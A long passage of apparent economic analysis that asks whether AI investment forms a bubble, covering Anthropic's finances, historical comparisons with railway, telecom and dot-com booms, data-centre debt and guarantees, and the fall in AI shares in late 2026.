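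In one version, researchers run the test on an early stretch of data, repeat it as they add later periods, and keep the strongest result. A more general version also moves the starting point, which helps to find several episodes in one series. Other researchers fit a curve in which the price rises faster and faster while its oscillations become more frequent. This method gives a date by which the pattern must end, but the date depends heavily on how they fit the curve.

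Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu used such an equation in a 2011 paper on the 1990s and traced the start of the Nasdaq index's explosive phase to mid-1995. The index rose from about 930 at that time to more than 5,000 in March 2000, then fell to about 1,100 in October 2002, still above its mid-1995 level. An investor who sold in mid-1995 would have been right about the bubble but missed years of gains.

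Even a test based on the price-to-earnings ratio can mistake a justified run-up for a bubble, because the ratio accounts for past growth but not for growth that investors have good reason to expect. Wang and Chen cite work by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who showed that shares in a new technology can rise and fall like a bubble while investors learn how useful it is, even if those investors behave rationally. Wang and Chen also cite a study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a sharp run-up in an industry's shares made a crash more likely but did not reliably lead to lower average returns, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that collapsed.

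Wang and Chen set out in detail how to run such tests on AI shares, but they propose the design without reporting results.

### The risk of building too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Both were defending spending they had already decided on.

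The reasoning resembles a shopkeeper's decision about how much stock to order. Let U be what a company loses if it builds too little and O what it loses if it builds too much. More capacity is worth building if the chance p that customers will need it satisfies:

p > O / (O + U)

Suppose a cloud company is considering $100 of extra capacity. If customers come, it makes $60 of profit on the capacity and keeps $100 of other business that would have gone to a rival, so U, the loss from not building, is $160. If they don't come, it loses $40 on idle chips. It should build if the chance of demand is above 20%, even though at a chance just above that the capacity would go unused almost four times out of five.

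However, if the company lost the $100 of other business, a rival would get it. For the industry as a whole, U is therefore only $60, and building pays only if the chance of demand is above 40%. When the chance is between 20% and 40%, each company is right to build, but the industry builds too much. The argument explains why sensible managers spend so heavily, but does not show that their combined spending is justified.

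Anthropic's third quarter shows that having too little capacity can be expensive. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing. If the same computing would have cost about 11% less under long contracts, the saving would have wiped out its operating loss. According to Nolan, Anthropic is now securing its own long-term capacity, partly to replace these rentals.

But an AI lab has much more to lose from excess capacity than Alphabet does. Customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many have made no long-term commitment, while Anthropic's computing contracts run for years. Its spending commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue. If demand falls far short, the company could fail, which is worse than losing some growth by building too little.

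### Few customers, recycled money and falling prices

A few customers provide much of Anthropic's revenue. Dina reports that two of them supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five supplied about 25% in the first nine months of 2026, so the company has become somewhat less dependent on each one. If all five left and revenue from the rest kept growing at the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would recover the lost revenue within three months. Recovery would take longer if growth slowed. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell their own competing models.

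Critics also suspect that AI companies are passing the same money back and forth. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55.2% of investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of the deals between AI firms, 46.4% by value were between companies that also had a supplier relationship. If both shares are measured by deal value, about a quarter of all investment in AI firms came from a supplier or customer. These economists, also at the Bank for International Settlements, think such deals can make sense because they help firms secure scarce inputs and because a supplier may know a young company better than outside investors do. They also warn that the deals make the industry's finances less transparent.

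Most of Anthropic's money comes from outside customers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment with Amazon, that would cover only 30% of its commitment. In the third quarter, Anthropic's customers paid it about $17 billion, and its computing bill was just under $10 billion.

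The suspicion fits OpenAI better, because investors cover much of its spending. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in one year, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that pay it with venture capital, and that revenue would also fall if the bubble burst.

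Price competition is a more direct threat to share prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used much more of the service. But if rivals force prices down faster than computing costs fall, extra usage will not protect the profit margin.

PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. It calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. A price war could therefore wipe out most of the value of shareholders' investment even if AI use kept growing every month.

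## Railways, telecoms and the dot-com boom as comparisons

Some writers call the AI boom a productive bubble because they expect investors to lose money but the infrastructure or knowledge to remain useful to others. Goswami (2026) makes this case in *The AI Investment Cycle*, written for the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. Goswami considers it highly likely that AI infrastructure will outlast the companies paying for it, as railways and optical fibre did. Investors would lose money if revenue fell short, even if AI kept improving. Goswami sees delay as the main risk, because organisations may take years to learn to use AI well and the financing may not last that long.

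### Perez's cycle of frenzy and crash

The economist Carlota Perez supplied the theory behind this view in a 2002 book. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from the industrial revolution to computing. In each, investors rush into the new technology and pay for more of it than anyone yet needs. Prices crash, governments write new rules, and over the following decades, which Perez calls a golden age, firms throughout the economy put the infrastructure to use. The frenzy has lasting effects because it funds national networks that cautious investors would not pay for before there was any traffic.

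"I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," Perez says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). But AI's place in her scheme of technological revolutions is unclear. Her *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) puts AI inside the computing revolution and compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread to every industry without being a revolution of their own. According to Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*, the usual argument for an AI bubble instead treats AI as the start of a sixth revolution, now in its speculative phase.

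If AI belongs to the computing revolution, the dot-com crash of 2000 might have been its big crash, and AI should now be spreading in calmer conditions. In a 2019 post quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, Perez wrote that computing had already had two frenzies and still no golden age. Her theory rests on five cases and has a turning point that can last for decades, so it offers little help in predicting when AI shares will crash. Perez doesn't expect a golden age to follow automatically. After the crisis of the 1930s, governments built welfare states and new financial institutions, and she thinks AI needs reforms on a similar scale.

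The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI breaks the pattern of earlier booms because revenue is surging at the same time as spending. The payments company Stripe says AI companies' revenue is growing faster than that of any earlier generation of companies it has seen. The fibre boom was different, because most of the new capacity had no customers. But AI revenue is still lower than spending.

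### What three booms left behind

Goswami supplies the table's figures for railway investment and mileage, for fibre and for the fall in the Nasdaq index.

| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, 1990s | Dot-com companies, to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak investment | About 7% of GDP | Slightly over 1% of GDP | Venture capital of about 1% of GDP |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds by 1850 | Almost 100% at carriers that failed | 78% for the Nasdaq |
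| What remained | 6,000 miles of railway by 1850 | 80 million miles of fibre | Software, skills and a few strong firms |
| Time until wide use | Trains ran once lines opened | About ten years | Ten to twenty years |

British railway shares roughly doubled before they peaked in 1845. Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of track that year, close to the total for the previous fifteen years. Buyers paid a deposit on each share and owed the rest, which the railway company could demand during construction. Shares fell after the Bank of England raised interest rates and promoters' forecasts proved too optimistic, but the demands for money continued. Construction spending peaked about two years after share prices did, and many shareholders were therefore still paying for investments they already regretted. Promoters had promised dividends of 10%, but the average was about 2%.

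American railroads relied more on bonds, and their failures did wider damage. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke and Company could not sell the bonds of the Northern Pacific Railway and stopped paying its own creditors. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for the first time, and a depression lasting several years followed. After another panic in 1893, companies controlling about a third of the country's railroad mileage went bankrupt. The track went on carrying freight for another half-century, but the bubble had still caused a depression that put people out of work in the 1870s.

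The fibre figure must count every strand in a cable separately, because 80 million miles of cable would circle the Earth more than 3,000 times. At the peak, 85% to 95% of the fibre was dark, meaning it carried no data. Some of that was good planning, since digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. But carriers also misjudged demand. Internet traffic had briefly doubled about every hundred days in the mid-1990s, or more than twelvefold growth a year, and carriers kept planning for that pace after growth had slowed to about one doubling a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground.

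WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the big fibre builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Their shareholders lost almost everything, and their lenders lost heavily. By 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that companies could build businesses they could not have afforded before, and Creative Strategies reports that the fibre was in full use by 2010. AI lab revenue has recently grown about as fast as internet traffic did in its best years. The carriers mistook a short burst of real growth in traffic for a long-term trend.

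The Nasdaq's fall from its March 2000 peak wiped out about $5 trillion, or roughly half of annual American GDP, and the index did not regain that peak until 2015. Losses spread well beyond technology investors. The S&P 500, which tracks large American companies in all industries, lost 49%, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

Investors who correctly predicted the growth of online shopping could still lose everything. Pets.com closed in 2000, and Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value and took about ten years to recover. Online shopping grew from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to 4% in 2010 and more than 10% by 2019.

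### Can sensible investors produce a bubble pattern?

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer two explanations of how they can. The first starts from a standard formula for the price of a share whose dividend grows at a constant rate g for ever, with r for the return investors require:

price = dividend / (r − g)

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a required return of 10%. If investors are sure that dividends will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If they think growth of 1% and 9% are equally likely, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth the average of $11.11 and $100, which is $55.56. Uncertainty raises the price because high growth adds far more value than low growth takes away.

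The share price in this example is also volatile. If the chance of high growth falls from 50% to 40%, the share loses 16% of its value, and if investors learn that growth will be 1%, it loses 80%. Pástor and Veronesi applied their version of the formula to Nasdaq companies and got prices and volatility similar to those of the late 1990s. The weak point is the assumption of constant growth. Nine-tenths of the $55.56 comes from the chance that dividends grow by 9% a year for ever, and no company can outgrow the economy for ever.

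Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe a different mechanism. While a technology is small, its failure would barely affect most people's wealth, so investors with diversified portfolios don't demand much extra return for the risk. Good news raises expected profits and share prices, but it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, after which a setback would hurt everything investors own. Because they couldn't diversify away that risk, investors demand a higher return as adoption becomes more likely, which pushes prices down. Late in the revolution, this effect can outweigh the rise in expected profits, so that good news makes prices fall.

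In this model, no one can predict the fall in share prices. It looks predictable afterwards partly because people study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found some support for the model in the dot-com years, when the Nasdaq became about twice as sensitive to movements in the wider market and its volatility tripled. They also found that American railroad shares fell further than other shares in 1857, when railroads had begun to spread beyond the Mississippi.

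Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original computer code and challenged this result. In their runs, prices rose and crashed only when the economy had to adopt or reject the technology on one fixed date. When adoption could happen at any time, the extra risk built up gradually and prices kept climbing. The mechanism also fits the dot-com record badly, because it requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but dot-com profitability collapsed along with share prices.

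Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to the end of 2025. The autumn of 2026 seemed to fit the 2009 model better, since AI shares fell while Nvidia was forecasting faster growth. But a few weeks of falling prices can have many causes, including worry about debt. Gutierrez and Ready's challenge to the model also does not refute the argument from uncertain growth, which does not depend on when the economy adopts the technology.

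### How often a run-up ends in a crash

Famous bubbles are a biased sample, because historians write about the run-ups that collapsed. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tried to correct for this by collecting every large run-up in American industries between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if its shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

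| Outcome | Run-ups | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

Over two years, returns on the whole sample matched those of the wider market, so an investor who sold after every run-up and bought the market instead would have gained nothing on average. Even correct warnings were usually early, since shares in the run-ups that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked.

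An average return of zero is still poor. The wider market also earned nothing over those two-year periods, but safe government bills would have returned about 10%. Crashes were more common after bigger run-ups. Among industries that had gained at least 50%, 20% crashed, compared with 53% of those that had gained at least 100% and 80% of those that had gained at least 150%. In a separate sample of 107 run-ups in 31 other countries, 53 ended in a crash.

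The American sample is effectively smaller than 40 run-ups, since four of them were parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s. Still, run-ups that crashed tended to have rising volatility, accelerating prices, heavy sales of new shares, and younger companies outperforming older ones. Sales growth did not separate the American run-ups that crashed from those that survived, which weakens the case of AI spending's supporters, who rely heavily on it. Anthropic's record share sale fits the pattern of heavy share sales before a crash, but it is only one sale, and Greenwood and colleagues measured share issues across whole industries.

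### How much would outlast an AI crash

Goldman's estimate of $765 billion in AI capital expenditure for 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP, although some of that building is abroad. That share is roughly twice the telecoms peak and a third of the railway peak. Goldman expects spending to average nearly $1.4 trillion a year from 2027 to 2031, which would be more than 4% of today's GDP.

The main weakness in the analogy is that railway track and fibre last for decades, while companies expect AI chips to last about six years at most. An asset with a shorter life must earn more each year to give the same return. To return 10% a year, $100 of track that lasts forty years must earn about $10 a year, while $100 of chips that last six years must earn about $23. Much of the fibre also went unused for years and still worked perfectly when customers arrived, whereas a chip left idle from 2026 until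 2036 would be close to worthless.

Railways and telecoms networks also had short-lived parts, such as locomotives and the electronics that send light through fibre, but much of the money went into long-lasting earthworks and buried cable. Data centre spending goes mostly into short-lived equipment. If equipment makes up about 80% of the cost, as Tully estimates, only about $150 billion of the 2026 spending is going into buildings and power supply that could last for decades. If demand for AI took ten years to catch up with supply, as demand for fibre did, most of what investors had paid for would be obsolete.

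The chips could still be useful if new owners took them over quickly. A glut would lower rents, so developers could have a few years of cheap computing. Knowledge and published models would last longer than the chips, since a trained model does not wear out.

Shomila Malik, a company founder whose views on the mobile industry appear in *What Happens After the Hype?*, thinks that adaptable infrastructure often decides whether a boom deflates slowly or bursts. People ended up using 3G phone networks for a different kind of mobile internet from the one telecoms companies had built them for. Many data centres could similarly take on other computing work. Power supply may be less flexible. Goswami points out that a gas plant or restarted nuclear reactor serving a single site cannot easily be moved if the site closes.

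AI computing is also in much heavier use than fibre was in 2000. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the United States, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024. But Goswami adds that many companies use less than half the capacity of their chips, and that some new data centres are for kinds of AI work that customers were not yet buying in large amounts. Heavy use does not guarantee a good return, since British railways carried passengers from the day they opened and still paid their investors 2%.

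The sources of funding also differ. Railway companies and new telecoms carriers depended on outside money from the start, while the largest hyperscalers have big profits from older businesses. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the telecoms carriers, which borrowed against revenue that never came. The comparison suits OpenAI better, because Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised. But Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts would resemble the payments that railway shareholders owed, because Anthropic would still have to pay after market sentiment had changed.

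AI spending is far more concentrated than railway spending was. Hundreds of companies promoted British railways, whereas a handful of hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products. These companies are rich enough that they could slow their spending without going bankrupt, which would limit the damage to lenders. But if two or three of them cut their orders in the same quarter, suppliers would lose a large part of their sales.

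Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) tested the dot-com comparison statistically in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*. They looked for links between research citations and share prices from 1994 to 2001, then checked whether the same patterns predicted prices from 2017 to 2024. The patterns did not, and the researchers concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. This is a reason not to use the timing of the dot-com boom and crash to predict AI's.

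### Judging each layer separately

The table simplifies the comparison behind the conclusion of Wang and Chen that only some parts of the industry contain bubbles.

| Layer | What supports prices | What could bring them down |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large profits and scarce products | Duplicate orders, and customers designing their own chips |
| Cloud companies | Established customers and strong finances | Building to keep up with rivals at a low return |
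| Data centres and power | Shortages of sites and electricity | Overbuilding, and loans that outlast the equipment |
| AI labs | Rapid adoption | High computing costs and similar models from rivals |
| Applications | Products built into a customer's daily work | Customers who can switch easily |

Wang and Chen see the strongest signs of a bubble in private valuations of AI labs, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and the weakest in profitable infrastructure companies such as Nvidia. On this view, some prices could collapse while others hold. They also note that infrastructure booms do not always end in a crash, citing cloud computing, a large building programme that produced lasting profits. Their review predates Anthropic's published accounts and share sale.

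But the stronger layers get much of their income from the weaker ones. Nvidia's profit depends on data-centre spending, and much of the cloud companies' contracted revenue depends on OpenAI. In 2000, Cisco was also a profitable supplier whose customers included fragile telecoms carriers. When they and other customers cut orders, Cisco's annual revenue fell by only about 15%, but its shares lost more than 80% of their value because investors had paid for rapid growth. The same fall in revenue would probably hurt Nvidia's shares less, because they are much cheaper relative to profit, but Nvidia's high profit margin could shrink quickly if chips stopped being scarce.

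## Debt, guarantees and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The largest cloud companies paid for most of the AI boom with their own cash until their spending outgrew it. For example, a company with $150 billion of operating cash flow that raises its data-centre spending from $100 billion to $175 billion goes from $50 billion of free cash flow to a $25 billion shortfall, before paying any dividends. Forecasts of hyperscaler spending for 2026 are about twice the combined profits of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in their 2025 financial years. Profit understates the cash a company takes in, because depreciation is an expense that uses no cash, but the gap helps explain why such profitable companies started to borrow.

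Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by July 2026, and Oracle, the smallest of the hyperscalers, was in a weaker position. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Oracle's cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in financial year 2026 and that it owed nearly $130 billion. A Bank of America analysis cited by Rogelberg found that the five main hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, about four times their average for the previous five years.

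In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues expected the industry to move from cash to debt, and it quickly did. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports US Federal Reserve figures showing that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. The same figures show that such debt rose from less than 6% of bond sales by non-financial companies with strong credit in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Companies may need to keep borrowing, since Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, compared with about 2.4% in 2026 on Goldman's figure.

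### Who pays if the lab cannot

Much of the borrowing is done by a company other than the one that needs the data centre. Suppose an AI lab wants computing for five years. It signs a take-or-pay contract with a cloud company at $1.4 billion a year, or $7 billion in all. The cloud company plans to buy $4 billion of chips but does not want to own the building, so a developer agrees to build it for $1 billion. The developer has $200 million and borrows the other $800 million from a private credit fund.

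The fund wants to know who will pay the rent, so the cloud company signs a five-year lease at $100 million a year before construction starts. The company has now committed to paying $500 million. But accounting rules treat the lease as not yet begun until the company can use the building, and don't count it as a liability before then.

Five years of rent will cover interest, upkeep and about $100 million of the loan, but the fund is worried about the other $700 million. So the cloud company adds a residual value guarantee, which promises that if it leaves after five years and the building is then worth less than $700 million, it will pay the difference.

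Suppose the lab fails after two years. The cloud company has received $2.8 billion and tries to recover the other $4.2 billion alongside the lab's other creditors. It still has the chips and can rent them to someone else, though probably for less if the lab failed in a wider slump. It owes $300 million of rent for the remaining three years, and if the building is worth only $450 million at the end, it owes another $250 million. The fund gets all its money back, because its loan depended on the cloud company's finances, not the lab's.

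Losses pass from one company to the next until they reach one that can meet its obligations, so the outcome is different if the cloud company is a neocloud that fails along with the lab. The fund takes over the building, sells it for $450 million and loses about $310 million of the $760 million it is still owed. The developer loses its whole $200 million.

OpenAI is the tenant at a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing, and Nvidia has promised to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, so the maximum is less than five months of profit at that rate. However, OpenAI's failure would also sharply reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would have to pay while its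 profits were falling.

Chip makers also guarantee the resale value of chips. If a lender fears that a $40,000 chip will be worth little in four years, the chip maker can promise to make up any shortfall below an agreed price, and the lender will then offer a larger loan. This guarantee also costs the chip maker most in a glut, when its new products are hard to sell.

### What the labs have promised

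Anthropic has promised to spend $681.6 billion under commitments that it cannot terminate and that don't depend on conditions. That is 76% of its total commitments, about five times the cash it held before its share sale, and ten years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

The best guide to OpenAI's binding commitments is the $718 billion or more it has under contract with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Oracle signed a $300 billion deal with it in September 2025. Accounting rules generally exclude from such totals any amount that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty, so most of the $718 billion should be binding. Spread evenly over ten years, the total would cost OpenAI about $72 billion a year, nearly twice its present revenue.

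A contract that a lab cannot cancel protects the supplier only while the lab can pay. A company in US bankruptcy can reject its contracts, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages that may be worth a fraction of the original sum. Oracle is the most exposed of the three suppliers. It has $260 billion of leases that have not yet begun, according to Rogelberg, and will owe developers that rent whether or not OpenAI pays.

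### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report on 13 November 2026, using information up to 28 October. It included a section on debt in the data-centre boom for the first time. Lichtenberg reports that Federal Reserve staff counted more than $1 trillion of leases not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees across Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The companies' ordinary debt was much smaller. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that this debt passed $800 billion in the second quarter, while Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that it would do so before the end of the year.

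The Federal Reserve warned that the $3 trillion is "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that the staff added up payments at face value, however far in the future they are due. Rent of $5 billion a year for 20 years counts as $100 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $57 billion today. The total also counts every guarantee as if it will be paid in full. In the example above, the cloud company's rent and its guarantee would add up to $1.2 billion on a building that cost $1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors point to the same overlap at Meta's campus in Louisiana, where Meta owes rent and has also guaranteed the value of the buildings. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely.

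Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' own filings for mid-2026 and reached $3.18 trillion:

| Type of promise | Total | Largest single amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Guarantees make up only about 4% of the total, or 7% including Nvidia's Ohio promise, signed in August. Most of the rest is rent and orders for the seven companies' own use, and some of it has little to do with AI, such as Alphabet's contracts for content. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much these companies would lose if a lab failed, and a better guide to how hard they would find it to stop spending. A hyperscaler that lost faith in AI would still have to pay for the buildings and equipment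 it had ordered, and developers and suppliers have borrowed in reliance on those orders.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and the utilities that power data centres. A 10% loss on that exposure would be about $100 billion, well below what American banks together earn in a year. The Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound and resilient.

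For the same report, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms in September and October what might shake the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, compared with half of 20 people in the spring. The next most common answer, named by 52%, was a broad fall in risky assets. Not all the worries about AI were about a bubble. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary in the Chinese financial press, lists AI-driven cyberattacks alongside high share prices and complicated financing. The survey is too small to show how likely a crash is, and people who work in markets often name whatever is in the news.

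### Supplier credit or manufactured demand

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing to it, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it. Alphabet has also given $43.8 billion of credit support to companies that own data centres.

Defenders of this financing can compare it with ordinary supplier credit, such as car makers' loans to car buyers. If the customer has real business, the loan only helps it buy sooner. Four-year-old chips rent for high prices, so guarantees on chip values would probably have cost little so far.

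Critics argue that Nvidia manufactures demand by funding its own customers. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in a neocloud that spent it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would report about $5.6 billion of profit on the sale at its recent profit margin. If the neocloud then failed, Nvidia would write off its $10 billion stake and lose $4.4 billion overall, roughly what the chips cost to make and sell. Before then, investors who valued Nvidia at 19 times its annual profit might have added more than $100 billion to its market value because of the sale.

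Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment took this risk in the late 1990s. They lent money to new carriers so that the carriers could buy more equipment, and when the carriers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the sales.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm and large private lender, calculated in August 2026 that chip and equipment companies had an operating margin of 41%, while companies making models and applications had a margin of minus 59%. Rogelberg reports that Slok concluded investors, not customers, were paying for the boom's profits. The calculation combines companies in very different positions and predates Anthropic's published accounts, which show a much better margin than minus 59%.

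The two readings differ on whether the customer could pay without the supplier's help. Anthropic's customers cover its computing bill, so its orders look like real demand. Some of OpenAI's orders would disappear if its investors, including its suppliers, stopped covering its losses. Suppliers are also putting more money at risk. At mid-year Nvidia had guaranteed $3.5 billion, and the guarantee it signed in August for the Ohio campus is 30 times that amount.

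The European Central Bank (ECB) thinks the deals make it hard to measure how much computing customers really want. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also described AI financing as opaque because companies own stakes in each other and have promised to buy from and fund each other. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned in its annual report in June that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Two lenders with claims on the same chips cannot both recover their money by selling them.

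Even honest supplier credit can lead to too much building, because it lets companies commit earlier in a race. BIS economists model this race in *The AI investment race* with contest theory, which studies rivals who all spend money to win a prize that only some of them will get. In a textbook contest, five equal companies chasing a $100 prize would spend $16 each, or $80 in total, leaving them a combined profit of $20. If the prize turns out to be worth only $60, they lose $20 between them, although each chose sensibly at the start.

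In the economists' model, fitted to company accounts and deal data, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times that amount where customers respond little to lower prices. If 1.5 were right for 2026, about $255 billion of Goldman's $765 billion would be excess. The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies are competing for a limited prize. If AI demand grows as capacity is added, customers would use much of the excess.

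### The fall from October to December

Nvidia's shares peaked in October 2026, while bond markets were calm. 樊 reports that, up to late October, the extra interest financially strong companies paid above the US government's rate had barely changed, although it had risen slightly for weaker borrowers. Some funds that lend to mid-sized companies were already limiting withdrawals as investors took out more money than they put in.

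On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after press reports about his private life. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* that Nvidia's shares fell by about 14% before partly recovering. The Federal Reserve published its report the next day. On 16 November Barr spoke in Milan about hidden commitments, and California sued OpenAI over the safety of its products.

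Nvidia forecast further growth on 17 November, but the selling continued. Baker records that in the week to 20 November Meta fell 12.6%, Alphabet 10.3%, SpaceX 8.4%, Microsoft 7.5% and Amazon 7.4%. By then Nvidia was down 32.7% since the start of the year and had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value since its peak. It had begun the year worth roughly $4.5 trillion, so it was worth about $3 trillion, or 12 times its annual profit at the time. This low multiple suggests that investors expected the profit to shrink.

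Shares in companies that rely on borrowing had fallen further. Since January Oracle had lost 48.1% and CoreWeave 44.8%, and Baker reports similar falls at other neoclouds. Oracle's bonds offered the high yields that investors normally demand from companies with a serious risk of default, so Oracle will pay more to borrow for future data centres. Anthropic's record share sale took place in the same week, so a fast-growing company could still raise money without borrowing.

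Baker thought share prices could partly recover. Rents for older chips kept rising, which gave little sign that demand for computing was weakening.

The drop in Nvidia's shares on 12 November clearly followed Huang's resignation. But even if the resignation caused the whole 14% drop, that is less than a third of Nvidia's decline from its peak, about 45% on these figures. The resignation also does little to explain why Meta, a customer of Nvidia, fell nearly as much the following week. The steep fall in Oracle's shares fits doubts about debt much better, because Oracle has borrowed heavily and depends on OpenAI. However, Baker's figures for Oracle and CoreWeave run from January, so they include some decline from before the autumn.

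The two causes overlap. Baker argues that Huang had arranged questionable financing deals that supported the whole AI economy, and that a successor might be unwilling or unable to continue them now that the American markets regulator was examining them. On that view, the resignation increased doubts about debt. Baker also says Nvidia sold tens of billions of dollars of chips to Chinese front companies and is likely to lose that revenue, which would hurt Nvidia even if every data centre covered its costs.

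Higher interest rates also pushed AI shares down. The ECB reported that rising energy prices had increased inflation, that major central banks had been tightening policy, and that long-term bond yields had risen considerably. Higher yields reduce what distant profits are worth today. At a required return of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today, and at 9% about $42. A rise of one percentage point would cut the value of such profits by about 9%, even if the outlook for AI stayed the same. It would also make new data centres more expensive to finance.

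### How a loss would spread, and what would contain it

Central banks worry most about a sudden stop in spending. The BIS warned in June that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back and turn the boom into a long investment slump. If hyperscalers cut their orders, "many borrowers across the supply chain could struggle to replace lost revenue" (BIS, quoted in Rogelberg). Those borrowers would include chip suppliers that had expanded their factories and developers that had borrowed to build for tenants who no longer wanted the space.

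High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders, rather than banks, hold many of the riskier loans, according to the Federal Reserve. In spring 2026 the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit. Direct losses to euro-area financial institutions were limited, but wider effects were larger, especially for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. AI companies still account for only 8% of all private credit, according to a BIS estimate cited in Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*.

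Secrecy could make a modest loss worse. Barr said that opaque financing can worsen a sell-off "as it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors know that some data-centre loans have failed but not who holds them, they may sell their shares in any fund that might be exposed. Lenders may then refuse credit even to borrowers whose tenants are still paying. This is partly why the BIS, according to The Next Web, compared the possible disruption in credit markets with 2008.

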